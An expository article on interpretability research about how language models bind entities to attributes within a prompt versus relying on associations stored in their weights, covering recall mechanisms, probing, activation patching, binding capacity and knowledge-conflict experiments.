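# Bindings formed in context versus associations stored in language-model weights

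## The two sources of an answer: the prompt and the weights

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It can draw on both the prompt, which is the text it has just received, and its weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted a large body of text well. The weights stay fixed after training. Very often either source would be enough for a correct answer, so it is impossible to tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

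Given the prompt "The nurse is male. The CEO is female. What is the CEO's gender?", a model that uses the second sentence answers "female". A model that falls back on what usually goes with the word "CEO" answers "male". According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, "CEO" occurs more often with male pronouns in training data, and "nurse" with female ones. A third model might register only that "male" and "female" have both occurred, not which belongs to whom, and it could do no better than chance. If the two genders in the prompt are swapped, the first two models both correctly answer "male", the first because the prompt says so and the second because of the association from training.

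The first model relies on an in-context binding, a link it builds from the current prompt between an entity (a person or thing, here the CEO) and an attribute (a property of that entity, here a gender). Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, point out that such links have to form "in the activations, rather than in the weights". Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes while processing a particular text. The paper's main test case requires both sources. The context places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The model has to use the prompt to find that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and its weights to identify that capital as Bangkok.

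The second model relies on a stored association, a link that training left in the weights and that the model can use without the prompt stating it. Some stored associations are factual, like Hungary and Budapest. Others are lexical, like "doctor" and "hospital", which tend to appear near each other but don't form a claim that could be true or false. A prompt can contradict a factual association, for instance by giving London as the capital of Poland. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and the altered prompt a counterfactual context. A lexical association has no fact to contradict, so an experimenter can only set up the task so that the familiar word is the wrong answer. The link between "CEO" and "male" is an intermediate case, since it reflects a real statistical pattern but doesn't determine the gender of any particular CEO.

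Researchers can measure the strength of a stored association by leaving out the information that the prompt would otherwise supply. The probabilities the model then gives to the possible answers are its prior. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models the words "a word related to doctor is" and compared the probability of "hospital" with that of an unrelated word. For facts, researchers can measure the prior with a bare opening such as "The capital of Hungary is".

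### How a model recalls what its weights hold

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. No layer replaces a vector outright. Each one adds to it, so that at every token position

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

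This running sum is the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes it as a workspace in which information accumulates from the first layer to the last.

Each layer adds the outputs of two components. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each position separately. Binding "CEO" to "female" in "The CEO is female" therefore requires attention, because the two words are at different positions. In most language models, information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "CEO" cannot contain anything about the word "female". The link can exist only at "female" or later.

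The standard account of factual recall comes largely from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they used roughly 1,200 factual queries that the model answered correctly. A typical query is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They then disabled parts of the computation to see how the answer changed.

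Recall turned out to have three steps. First, the early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token ("Music") with many things that training linked to that subject. The relation ("is owned by") then passes to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers copy the fitting attribute from the enriched vector to that position, where the model makes its prediction.

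To study the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues found the 50 vocabulary words that scored highest for the subject's vector and counted how many occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers, nearly half did. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When the researchers cancelled the output of early feed-forward layers, ten layers at a time, the share of words found in the passages fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. To study the last step, they blocked attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, which cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the queries, the top word in at least one attention update was already the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates.

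The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its method. Reading a mid-network vector as a list of vocabulary words is an approximation, and is least accurate in the early layers. Blocking attention in some layers does not remove information that moved between token positions in earlier ones. Attention heads can also store associations themselves, as well as read out what the feed-forward layers store. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head held the link between subject and attribute.

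Later work mostly supports this outline but complicates the details. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some heads draw on the subject, others on the relation, and others on both, and that their contributions add up to the answer. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found the expected late retrieval step in GPT-2 small. It also found that the relation plays a role as early as the first feed-forward layer, which had seemed unimportant in tests that deleted components one at a time.

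Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) report the largest exception in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, based on similar tests of 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the account, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than feed-forward layers. One of their tests did not show this, and their conclusion rests on a harsher intervention that removes a component's output. The location of stored facts therefore probably varies between model families, and a finding about one family's feed-forward layers may not hold for another's.

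The question can be answered more directly in models small enough to assemble by hand. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer built around a frozen feed-forward layer with a known set of facts. The experimenters then replace that layer with one that holds different facts. If the answers change to match, the transformer was taking its facts from the layer rather than memorising them in its attention weights. A few changes to the architecture, such as removing the residual connections, were enough to make the answers match the new facts.

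The enrichment step matters for experiments on binding because it can add associations before the model has any information about the question. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes before the relation, so the early layers add irrelevant associations along with relevant ones. *Summing Up the Facts* likewise found that the heads drawing on the subject extract attributes that the question did not call for. These studies tested facts, not stereotypes, but "CEO" plausibly works as named subjects do. If so, the vector at "CEO" contains some trace of "male" in every prompt that includes the word, whatever the prompt says about the CEO afterward.

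### Looking inside: probes and patches

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from a model's activations. The usual method, described by Jin and Rinard (2024) in *Latent Causal Probing*, is to run the model on labelled texts and train the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a very simple probe for countries. They averaged the activations for each country and subtracted the average over all countries, which left one direction per country. The probe assigns a new activation to the country whose direction it matches best, or to none if every match is weak. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not how it got there or whether the model uses it. If most nurses in the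 training prompts are female, for example, a probe for gender at the word "nurse" can score well by recognising the word, even if the sentence around it contributes nothing.

Activation patching goes further because it changes the computation. In the version that Feng and Steinhardt used, the experimenter runs the model on one context and saves its activations, runs it on a second context, replaces the activations at one chosen position in the first run with those from the second, and asks the question again. If the answer changes, the activations at that position mattered. Feng and Steinhardt also froze the activations at later positions in the context, so that the swap could not spread through the rest of it before the question arrived. Wang scores the effect as a recovery:

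R = (patched − conflict) / (neutral − conflict),

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer over the tempting one, in a prompt with a competing association (conflict), in a matched prompt without one (neutral), and in the conflict prompt after the swap (patched). With invented values of 8, 16 and 14 respectively, R is 6/8, or 0.75, meaning that the swap restored three quarters of what the association had cost.

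Patching is also ambiguous, because a residual-stream vector carries the word, its stored associations and any binding, and swapping the vector transfers all three. Interpreting the result depends largely on choosing a second prompt that differs from the first in only one of them.

### Agreeing, arbitrary and opposing pairs

In all the experiments that separate the two sources, researchers choose which entity to pair with which attribute. The pair can agree with the stored association (a male CEO), oppose it (a female CEO), or be arbitrary, with no stored association either way, as when a prompt puts a made-up person in a randomly chosen country.

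Suppose that a hypothetical model uses the binding on 70% of trials. On the other 30% it follows the stored association if there is one, and otherwise picks at random between the two candidates in the prompt. On agreeing pairs it scores 70% + 30% = 100%, because the association gives the right answer whenever the model doesn't use the binding. On arbitrary pairs it scores 70% + 15% = 85%, because half of its random picks are right. On opposing pairs it scores 70%, because the association is always wrong. The table compares this model with three purer ones.

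| What decides the answer | Agreeing | Arbitrary | Opposing | 90% agreeing, 10% opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, always | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binding on 70% of trials, otherwise association or coin toss | 100% | 85% | 70% | 97% |
| Association, or coin toss where there is none | 100% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Only which words are present | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is the most worrying. Ordinary text consists mostly of agreeing pairs, so a test drawn from it will too. On such a test, a model that never binds scores 90%, only ten percentage points below a model that always binds.

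If the prompt mentions K attributes, a guess among them is right 1/K of the time. This rate is the present-set baseline, and an arbitrary-pair score means little without it. For example, a score of 50% is chance with two candidates but well above chance with ten. Feng and colleagues likewise assume that a model whose binding information they have erased will guess between the two attributes in the context and be right half the time.

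With two candidates, adding the agreeing and opposing scores and subtracting 100% cancels out the association and leaves the share of trials on which the binding decided (100 + 70 − 100 = 70). In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a small Dutch BERT model, an older type of language model, on 26 million words from books and fitted a linear probe for gender. When applied to job titles in sentences such as "The woman is a plumber", the probe matched the gender of the sentence's subject in 82.55% of stereotypical sentences and 43.71% of anti-stereotypical ones. The calculation gives about 26%, much less than the first score alone would suggest. This estimate is rough because the set contains more sentences about women than about men, and the unmarked Dutch job titles lean male whoever the subject is. WinoBias, a 2018 test of how systems resolve pronouns, uses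 the same comparison. As Klein and colleagues describe it, a system passes only if it does equally well on both kinds of sentence.

All three conditions were used together in earlier work on in-context learning, where a model labels a new example after seeing labelled ones in the prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compared natural labels, labels unrelated to the task, and flipped labels (positive reviews marked negative). A model that follows flipped labels should score well below 50% accuracy against the true ones. Large models did, but small models' accuracy barely changed, and GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about 50%.

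A score near 50% on opposing pairs is hard to interpret and can easily mislead. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given inverted examples of film-review sentiment produced the inverted label 51.6% of the time on one dataset and 52.6% on another. The paper emphasizes an "override rate" of exactly zero, but it defines that rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and the inverted one, which is zero for any model because no answer can match both. The scores near 52% might come from a model that follows the prompt half the time and its prior the other half, or from one that is guessing. By the arithmetic above, the first would score about 75% on arbitrary pairs and the second 50%, so testing those pairs would distinguish the two.

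The arithmetic also assumes that the model has stored the association an opposing pair is meant to contradict. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that small models given a false author for a book almost never answered with the real one. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models (a family of open research models) of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the real authors even without the false statement, so their answers are not evidence that the prompt overrode a stored association.

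A second assumption is that the binding works equally often in all three conditions. But a strong association might interfere with forming the binding, and the opposing score would then mix two different failures.

Accuracy can also stay the same when a stored association greatly changes a model's probabilities. One of Wang's prompts defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", with "hospital" as the tempting wrong answer. The neutral control is the same prompt with "doctor" replaced by "class", which has no such association with "hospital". Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, gave "forest" a higher probability than "hospital" in both versions, so it scores as correct on both. But the odds of "forest" over "hospital" were about 19 million to one with "class" and about 3,000 to one with "doctor".

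### Other ways to be right without a binding

There are other rival explanations besides memory. A model may simply pick an attribute that occurs in the prompt, which is the word-presence strategy in the last row of the table. It may favour the most recent attribute. It may also go by position, pairing each attribute with the nearest entity, or pairing the first attribute with the first entity and the second with the second.

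The opening prompt is a poor test of this. It opposes the stored association, as it should, but "female" is both the right answer and the last gender mentioned, so a model that repeats the most recent candidate gets it right. Feng and Steinhardt found that moving attributes to later positions in a context raised the probability the model gave them, regardless of which entity they belonged to.

Counterbalancing resolves most of this. Varying which role has which gender, which sentence comes first, and which role the question is about gives eight versions of the prompt. Across the eight, a model that uses the binding scores 100%, while one that follows the association, repeats the first or last gender, or picks either at random scores 50%. When Feng and colleagues tested a probe on contexts about the genders of people in stereotyped jobs, they similarly swapped the order of two sentences in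 half of the contexts.

The eight versions can't rule out pairing by position, because in each one every gender is right beside its role and the two lists run in the same order. Detecting it requires a different sentence structure. In "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively", a rule based on nearness fails because the name closest to "France" is Bob, but matching by order still works. To make order-matching fail too, Feng and colleagues wrote contexts that introduce Alice and Bob as friends and then give Bob's country before Alice's. Order-matching may not always count as a mistake, however. A model could keep track of who has what by numbering the pairs internally, and in plain sentences its behavior would look the same as if it used the marker vectors that Feng and Steinhardt propose as the mechanism of binding.

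## Experiments with arbitrary pairs, where memory cannot help

If a prompt says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, a model can't work out who lives where from associations stored in its weights. Training has probably left no link between these names and countries, and even a faint link wouldn't help consistently, because the next prompt will put Alice somewhere else. Much of the research on binding uses pairs like these, which a program draws anew for every trial. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses a pool of 523 names and a pool of 224 objects in most of its datasets. That allows about 117,000 pairs, so a chance association in a few of them would hardly change the average result.

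Random pairing does not remove every effect of training, since a model may find "France" a more likely word than "Laos" regardless of who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt therefore ask about every person in each context, so that a model that always prefers France scores only 50%. Their main task also requires the model to remember that Paris is the capital of France. But the link between the person and the country can only come from the prompt, and in some of their other tasks, such as naming the food each person likes, the answer also appears in the prompt.

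### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that a model puts matching tags on the two members of each pair. If a context places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, Alice and France carry tag 0, and Bob and Thailand carry tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. They propose that each tag is a vector, and that the model simply adds it to the vector for the word:

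Z = f(word) + b(k).

Here Z is the activation at the word's position, f(word) depends only on the word, and b(k) depends only on k, the number of the pair. The functions f and b differ between entities and attributes, so Alice's tag and France's can be different vectors, as long as the model matches them.

The researchers tested this mostly on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. They first replaced the whole activation at one country with the activation from the same slot in another context. If Italy's activation replaces France's, the model should now place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok, because the new activation carries a new word but the same tag. The answers changed as predicted. Next they altered the model's position information as if the two countries' activations had swapped places in the text. This had little effect, so the model was not simply pairing each person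 with the nearest country.

The most direct test changes the tag and leaves the word alone. To isolate the tag, Feng and Steinhardt took the average activation of second-slot countries over many contexts and subtracted the average for first-slot countries. Since the countries in both slots are random, their word components have the same average and cancel out. What remains is

Δ = b(1) − b(0).

Adding Δ at France and subtracting it at Thailand exchanges the two tags:

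f(France) + b(0) + Δ = f(France) + b(1)

f(Thailand) + b(1) − Δ = f(Thailand) + b(0).

All the words are in their original positions, but Alice's tag now matches Thailand's. The table shows the share of answers that still agreed with the original text.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
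| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Scores near zero mean that the model almost always gave the other person's answer. If the exchange had merely damaged the model, it would have guessed and scored about 50%. Exchanging both sets of tags, which restores the original matches, also restored accuracy. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Stored associations can't explain the reversal, because the exchange doesn't change f(France), which contains whatever training linked to "France".

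The tags also seem to be largely independent of the subject matter. In contexts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and substituted ones estimated from a different task. Accuracy on capitals was 80% with tags from the food task and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the capitals task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Editing the tags also affected further reasoning. In a harder task, the question states which colour the resident of each city likes, so the model has to get from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to a colour. Exchanging one set of tags cut LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and exchanging both sets restored it.

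Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in a multiple-choice format, where the prompt assigned letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative" before showing a film review. They replaced the activations at the ends of the option lines with those from a prompt with the letters reversed. This was almost enough to reverse the model's answers, even though the text at those positions was the same in both prompts. The activations there evidently held the letter itself, without an intermediate tag. Binding vectors are therefore common but not universal. Feng and colleagues later built their propositional probes on binding vectors. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a similar exchange of activations to study how training produces such mechanisms.

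### What the tags encode

Dai and colleagues found that the tag largely reflects the order in which the pairs appear. They gave Llama 2-7B contexts with seven pairs, such as one beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and looked for the directions in which these varied most. Along one of these directions, the boxes followed the order of the context, whatever their letters.

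Pushing Box Z's activation along this direction changed which object the model produced for that box. One step made it complete "Box Z contains the" with "stone", two steps with "map", and six steps with "meat", the content of the seventh box. The control is imprecise, since in this example three steps gave "map" again and the model never produced "coat", the content of the fourth box.

This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving activations to new positions hardly mattered, because they moved the activations after the model had computed them, when the tags were already in place. Order matters earlier, while the model is reading the text and assigning the tags. Dai and colleagues also padded some contexts so that boxes with different places in the order stood at the same token position, to check that the direction tracks order and not the count of words. Numbering the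 pairs is probably a large part of how these models bind.

### Three ways to find the partner

The evidence for binding vectors comes mostly from contexts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that order becomes unreliable in the middle. They conclude that models combine three retrieval mechanisms:

- **Positional:** the model works out that the question concerns, say, the second pair, and goes to the second pair.
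- **Lexical:** the model looks for the pair that contains the word in the question.
- **Reflexive:** the model holds a pointer to the answer word and goes to wherever that word stands in the prompt.

The lexical mechanism is a form of in-context binding. It gets from "Ann" to "ale" only because the prompt says that Ann loves ale. Despite its name, it does not use stored word associations such as the one between "doctor" and "hospital".

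To separate the mechanisms, the researchers use pairs of prompts for which each mechanism leads to a different answer. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers run the model on the second prompt, save the activation at the last position just before the model retrieves the answer, and copy it into the model's run on the first prompt.

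| What the copied activation carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The number of the pair (second) | jam |
| The word in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

With 20 groups of three words each, position almost completely determined Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's answers at the two ends of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of them, and many other answers came from groups close to the one that position pointed to. Of the other two mechanisms, the lexical one contributed more when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive one contributed more when it came first. This is probably because information flows only forwards through the text. In "Tim loves tea", a model asked who loves tea cannot find "Tim" by searching for a position marked "tea", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and so cannot carry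 information about it. The model first has to obtain a pointer to "Tim" from later in the text.

A simpler possible explanation for the answer "pie" is that the copied activation already contained the finished answer. To test this, the researchers made the answer to the second prompt "cod", a word missing from the first. If the activation had contained the finished answer, the model would have said "cod". It did not, but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later. The activation at the earlier layer therefore held only a pointer, which was useless in a prompt without the word.

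Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the mixture in all nine models they tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They extended the test to ten tasks for two of the models. They also wrote a formula that predicts the probability of each candidate answer from a broad hump around the position and a sharp peak for each of the other two mechanisms. On one task with Gemma, its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simpler formula, in which position alone picks out a single candidate, scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating every candidate as equally likely. The broad hump without the two peaks scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in its group. The 0.95 measures how closely two sets of averaged probabilities match, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts, although the paper describes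 it as 95% agreement.

As the researchers added more filler sentences between the pairs, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal blurred, especially for the first half of the list. They suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Several relations for each entity

In ordinary text a person has a birthplace, a home and a job, and a tag that only numbers the person can't distinguish these. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models use two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. In one of their texts, Sean hails from Phoenix and resides in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin. Berlin belongs in cell (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation. In Llama 3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they could read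 both numbers from the activations at the attribute words. Plotted along the two most informative directions, these activations formed a rough grid.

Indirect questions, such as "If Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?", tested whether the models use the grid. To answer, the model has to take the relation from the example and the person from the question. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

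However, the relation number reflects the meaning of a relation as well as a count. Attributes introduced by "works as" and "serves as" were close together on the grid, and far from those introduced by "hates being". The model must have learned this similarity in meaning during training. Because the pairs are arbitrary, a model cannot recall from memory who has which attribute, but it still uses what it has learned about words to organise the bindings. The study used synthetic texts and does not show how a model computes the two numbers.

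### How many pairs a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, paired each of K entities with a random task and asked models for one entity's task. They define capacity as the K at which accuracy is halfway between its single-pair level and chance. Among 11 models of up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised capacity by about three quarters.

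A coarser test covered 29 models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their thresholds ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the test's maximum. The median was 3 for models with pre-2023 training recipes and 16 for newer ones. Size alone does not explain the range, because Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters all had thresholds between 3 and 6.

A threshold of 3 is weaker evidence of binding than it seems. Ravulapalli and Chadha set chance at 4%, the rate for guessing among all the tasks in their pool, rather than at the present-set baseline of 1/K for K pairs. A model that picks at random from the tasks in the prompt would score 100% with one pair and 50% with two, which is already below its halfway mark of 52%. A test with eight pairs, where the present-set baseline is 12.5%, gives better evidence. Four models with thresholds below eight still scored between 27% and 38%, so they were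 binding some of the time. After 256 tokens of unrelated filler, all eight models in this test scored between 10% and 31%.

Accuracy also can't show whether a model lost the link or kept it and failed to find it, because both failures can produce the same accuracy curve. When Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict individual errors, a pair's position in the list helped, but the overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing. This counts against the idea that the models fail simply because they run out of distinct directions for different entities.

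Another limit is how many bindings a model can hold at one token. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the word "food" is bound to both people. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that most models, including GPT-4o and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, struggle with questions about such sentences. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could answer them, so results from small open models may understate what current models can do.

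Bogdan and Lindsey also probed Qwen3-32B's activations as it read descriptions of eight characters. From the activations at one character's description, a probe could read both that character's trait and the previous character's. The model used the information about the previous character for some purposes, such as working out who came after Alice. But to name the tall character, it used the tokens that described that character, even though a probe could also read the trait at the next character's description. So a probe can find a binding at a position that the model doesn't use to answer the question.

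### Retrieval on demand

A model could keep an up-to-date record of who has what, or it could wait for a question and then gather the relevant parts of the text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, compared these possibilities using stories about seven boxes, in which instructions add, remove and move objects. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B at the last word before the answer. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes that predicted which box an object was in stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The model seems to gather the contents of one box once the question names that box.

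A failed probe is weak evidence on its own, since the record could exist in a form that a simple classifier can't read. The model's mistakes are stronger evidence. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks a removed object as gone without using the information about which box it was removed from. If the hat is in Box 3, the instruction "Remove the hat from Box 0" should change nothing, but CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of such trials, and Llama 3.1-70B did so in 49%. The standard version of the task doesn't reveal this error because each object is in only one box.

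Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reach a similar conclusion for swaps. Their prompts put a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, swap the two, and ask what Box R contains. They patched activations in Gemma 2-9B and found that information about the sock travels directly from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passes through the swap instruction and the question. The model apparently leaves the original pairs unchanged and applies the swap while answering.

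They also identified a group of attention heads that passes on the location of the correct object rather than its identity. Copying these heads' attention pattern from a prompt that called for a different box strongly raised the score of the object at the new location. Copying it from a prompt with different objects but the same location had almost no effect. Altogether, 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy. Random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

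Retrieval on demand may also explain a result that otherwise looks like a failure to bind. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave one object two colours. A typical text makes a cup blue in reality and green in a painting, and ends with "Consider the cup." The colours were chosen at random from a set of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. At the final "cup", probes on Qwen2.5-3B identified the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, so the activations keep the two contexts apart. But because the text contains only one object, these results don't show that the colours are bound to the cup.

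The researchers then added a second object with a real and a painted colour of its own. Where the text mentioned the first object, the probes read its colours only slightly more accurately than those of the second, by 0.07 in Qwen and 0.09 in Pythia-2.8B. This advantage fell to about zero within roughly 16 filler sentences. Yet with two objects and two contexts, retrieval accuracy was 85% in Qwen and 45% in Pythia.

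Steele and colleagues conclude that the model rereads the colour from its source when a question requires it. "Consider the cup" doesn't require a colour, so the model would have little need to collect the cup's colours by that point. This explanation fits Qwen better than Pythia, whose low retrieval score suggests that it often failed to bind the colours at all.

### What arbitrary pairs leave out

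These experiments use pairs for which the weights store no association, so they cannot show whether a model still uses a binding when a stored association contradicts it. A model that followed stored associations whenever it had them, and used the binding otherwise, would score 100% on arbitrary pairs and 0% on pairs that contradict a stored association. A model that always used the binding would score 100% on both. On arbitrary pairs, the two models could have identical tags and respond identically to every swap of those tags, so only a prompt that contradicts a stored association can distinguish them.

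## Experiments that contradict a memorised fact

To test whether a model uses a stored association or the prompt, researchers first find a question that the model can already answer. They then write a passage containing a different answer, put it before the question, and record whether the model gives the passage's answer, the memorised answer or neither.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this with a method called entity substitution. Their program takes a passage that answers a question and replaces every mention of the answer with another name, date or number. In one passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the question is whom the US fought in the First World War. "Taiwan" follows the passage, "Germany" comes from the weights, and all remaining answers count as "other". The usual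 summary is the memorisation ratio:

M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, M is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the "other" answers, so a model with 2 original, 5 substitute and 93 other answers would also score 29%. This omission matters because Longpre and colleagues found many "other" answers, even though they used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage.

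Their main model was T5, which they trained to answer questions from passages. M was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in that set. On the training questions, M rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

The models could use an altered passage, but whether they did depended partly on how reliable passages had been in training. The less relevant the training passages were, the more often a model later ignored an altered one. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, M on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise found ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions for a model that had learned to read many passages at once.

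### Results on recent models

Fouilhé and colleagues used a minimal version of the design on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Pairing 218 countries with almost every possible false capital produced 47,299 such prompts. On average, the models gave the memorised answer 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company founders. Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often.

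Question wording often had a larger effect than model size. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but preferred it in 95% of cases when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In the Pythia models, stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to between 85% and 97%. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduced the share of memorised answers by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats prompts in general.

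In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested commercial models, including two released in 2026, on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each prompt contained one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered according to the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

These models had answered only 46–62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence, so in many cases the sentence contradicted no correct stored fact. But this explains little of the result, because in a variant that first reminded the model of its own answer ("You said..."), Claude still followed the false sentence on 93.2% of the questions it had answered correctly, and GPT-5.5 on 98.2%.

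The models followed the false sentence less often when their original answer appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In this setup, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. For the one-third of questions with the most popular subjects, the rates were 71.7% and 71.0%. Jeripity Venkata proposes that the earlier turn activates the stored fact, which then competes with the new sentence.

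However, the earlier turn also puts the original answer into the prompt, so the model might repeat it from there without drawing on its weights again. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes an earlier finding that models kept a wrong answer more often if it appeared anywhere in the context. The effect of popularity suggests that the weights also matter, but a model may simply give up a guess about an obscure film more easily than a confident answer about a famous one. Putting a random wrong answer into the earlier turn would help to separate these explanations.

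Jeripity Venkata also proposes that models in early studies tended to keep to their memorised answers because the studies substituted a false answer into a passage whose other details still fit the original one. Fouilhé and colleagues found some support for this. When they replaced the single false sentence with a fluent paragraph that elaborated on it, all 31 models followed the prompt more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. But Jeripity Venkata's false sentences had no supporting detail, and the commercial models followed nearly all of them. Changes in how companies train their models are at least as likely to explain the difference from the early studies.

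### How far a context shifts an answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define two measures that also include changes in probability too small to alter the answer. The persuasion score of a context c, for a question q about some entity, is

ψ(c) = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. The first probability is the model's probability for an answer after reading the context, and p(a | q) is the average of that probability over all contexts. A score of zero means that the context makes no difference. The susceptibility of the entity, for the same question, is the average persuasion score over contexts:

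χ = Σ p(c) × ψ(c).

Suppose that there are only two contexts, equally likely, and each names a different city as the capital of an invented country. If each context raises its own city to 90%, both cities average 50%, and each context has a persuasion score of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

The country's susceptibility is therefore also 0.37. For Hungary, suppose that the probability of Budapest is 99% after a context that names Budapest and 81% after one that names London, with the rest going to London. The average for Budapest is 90%, and the scores are

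Budapest context: 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.071

London context: 0.81 × ln(0.81/0.90) + 0.19 × ln(0.19/0.10) = 0.037.

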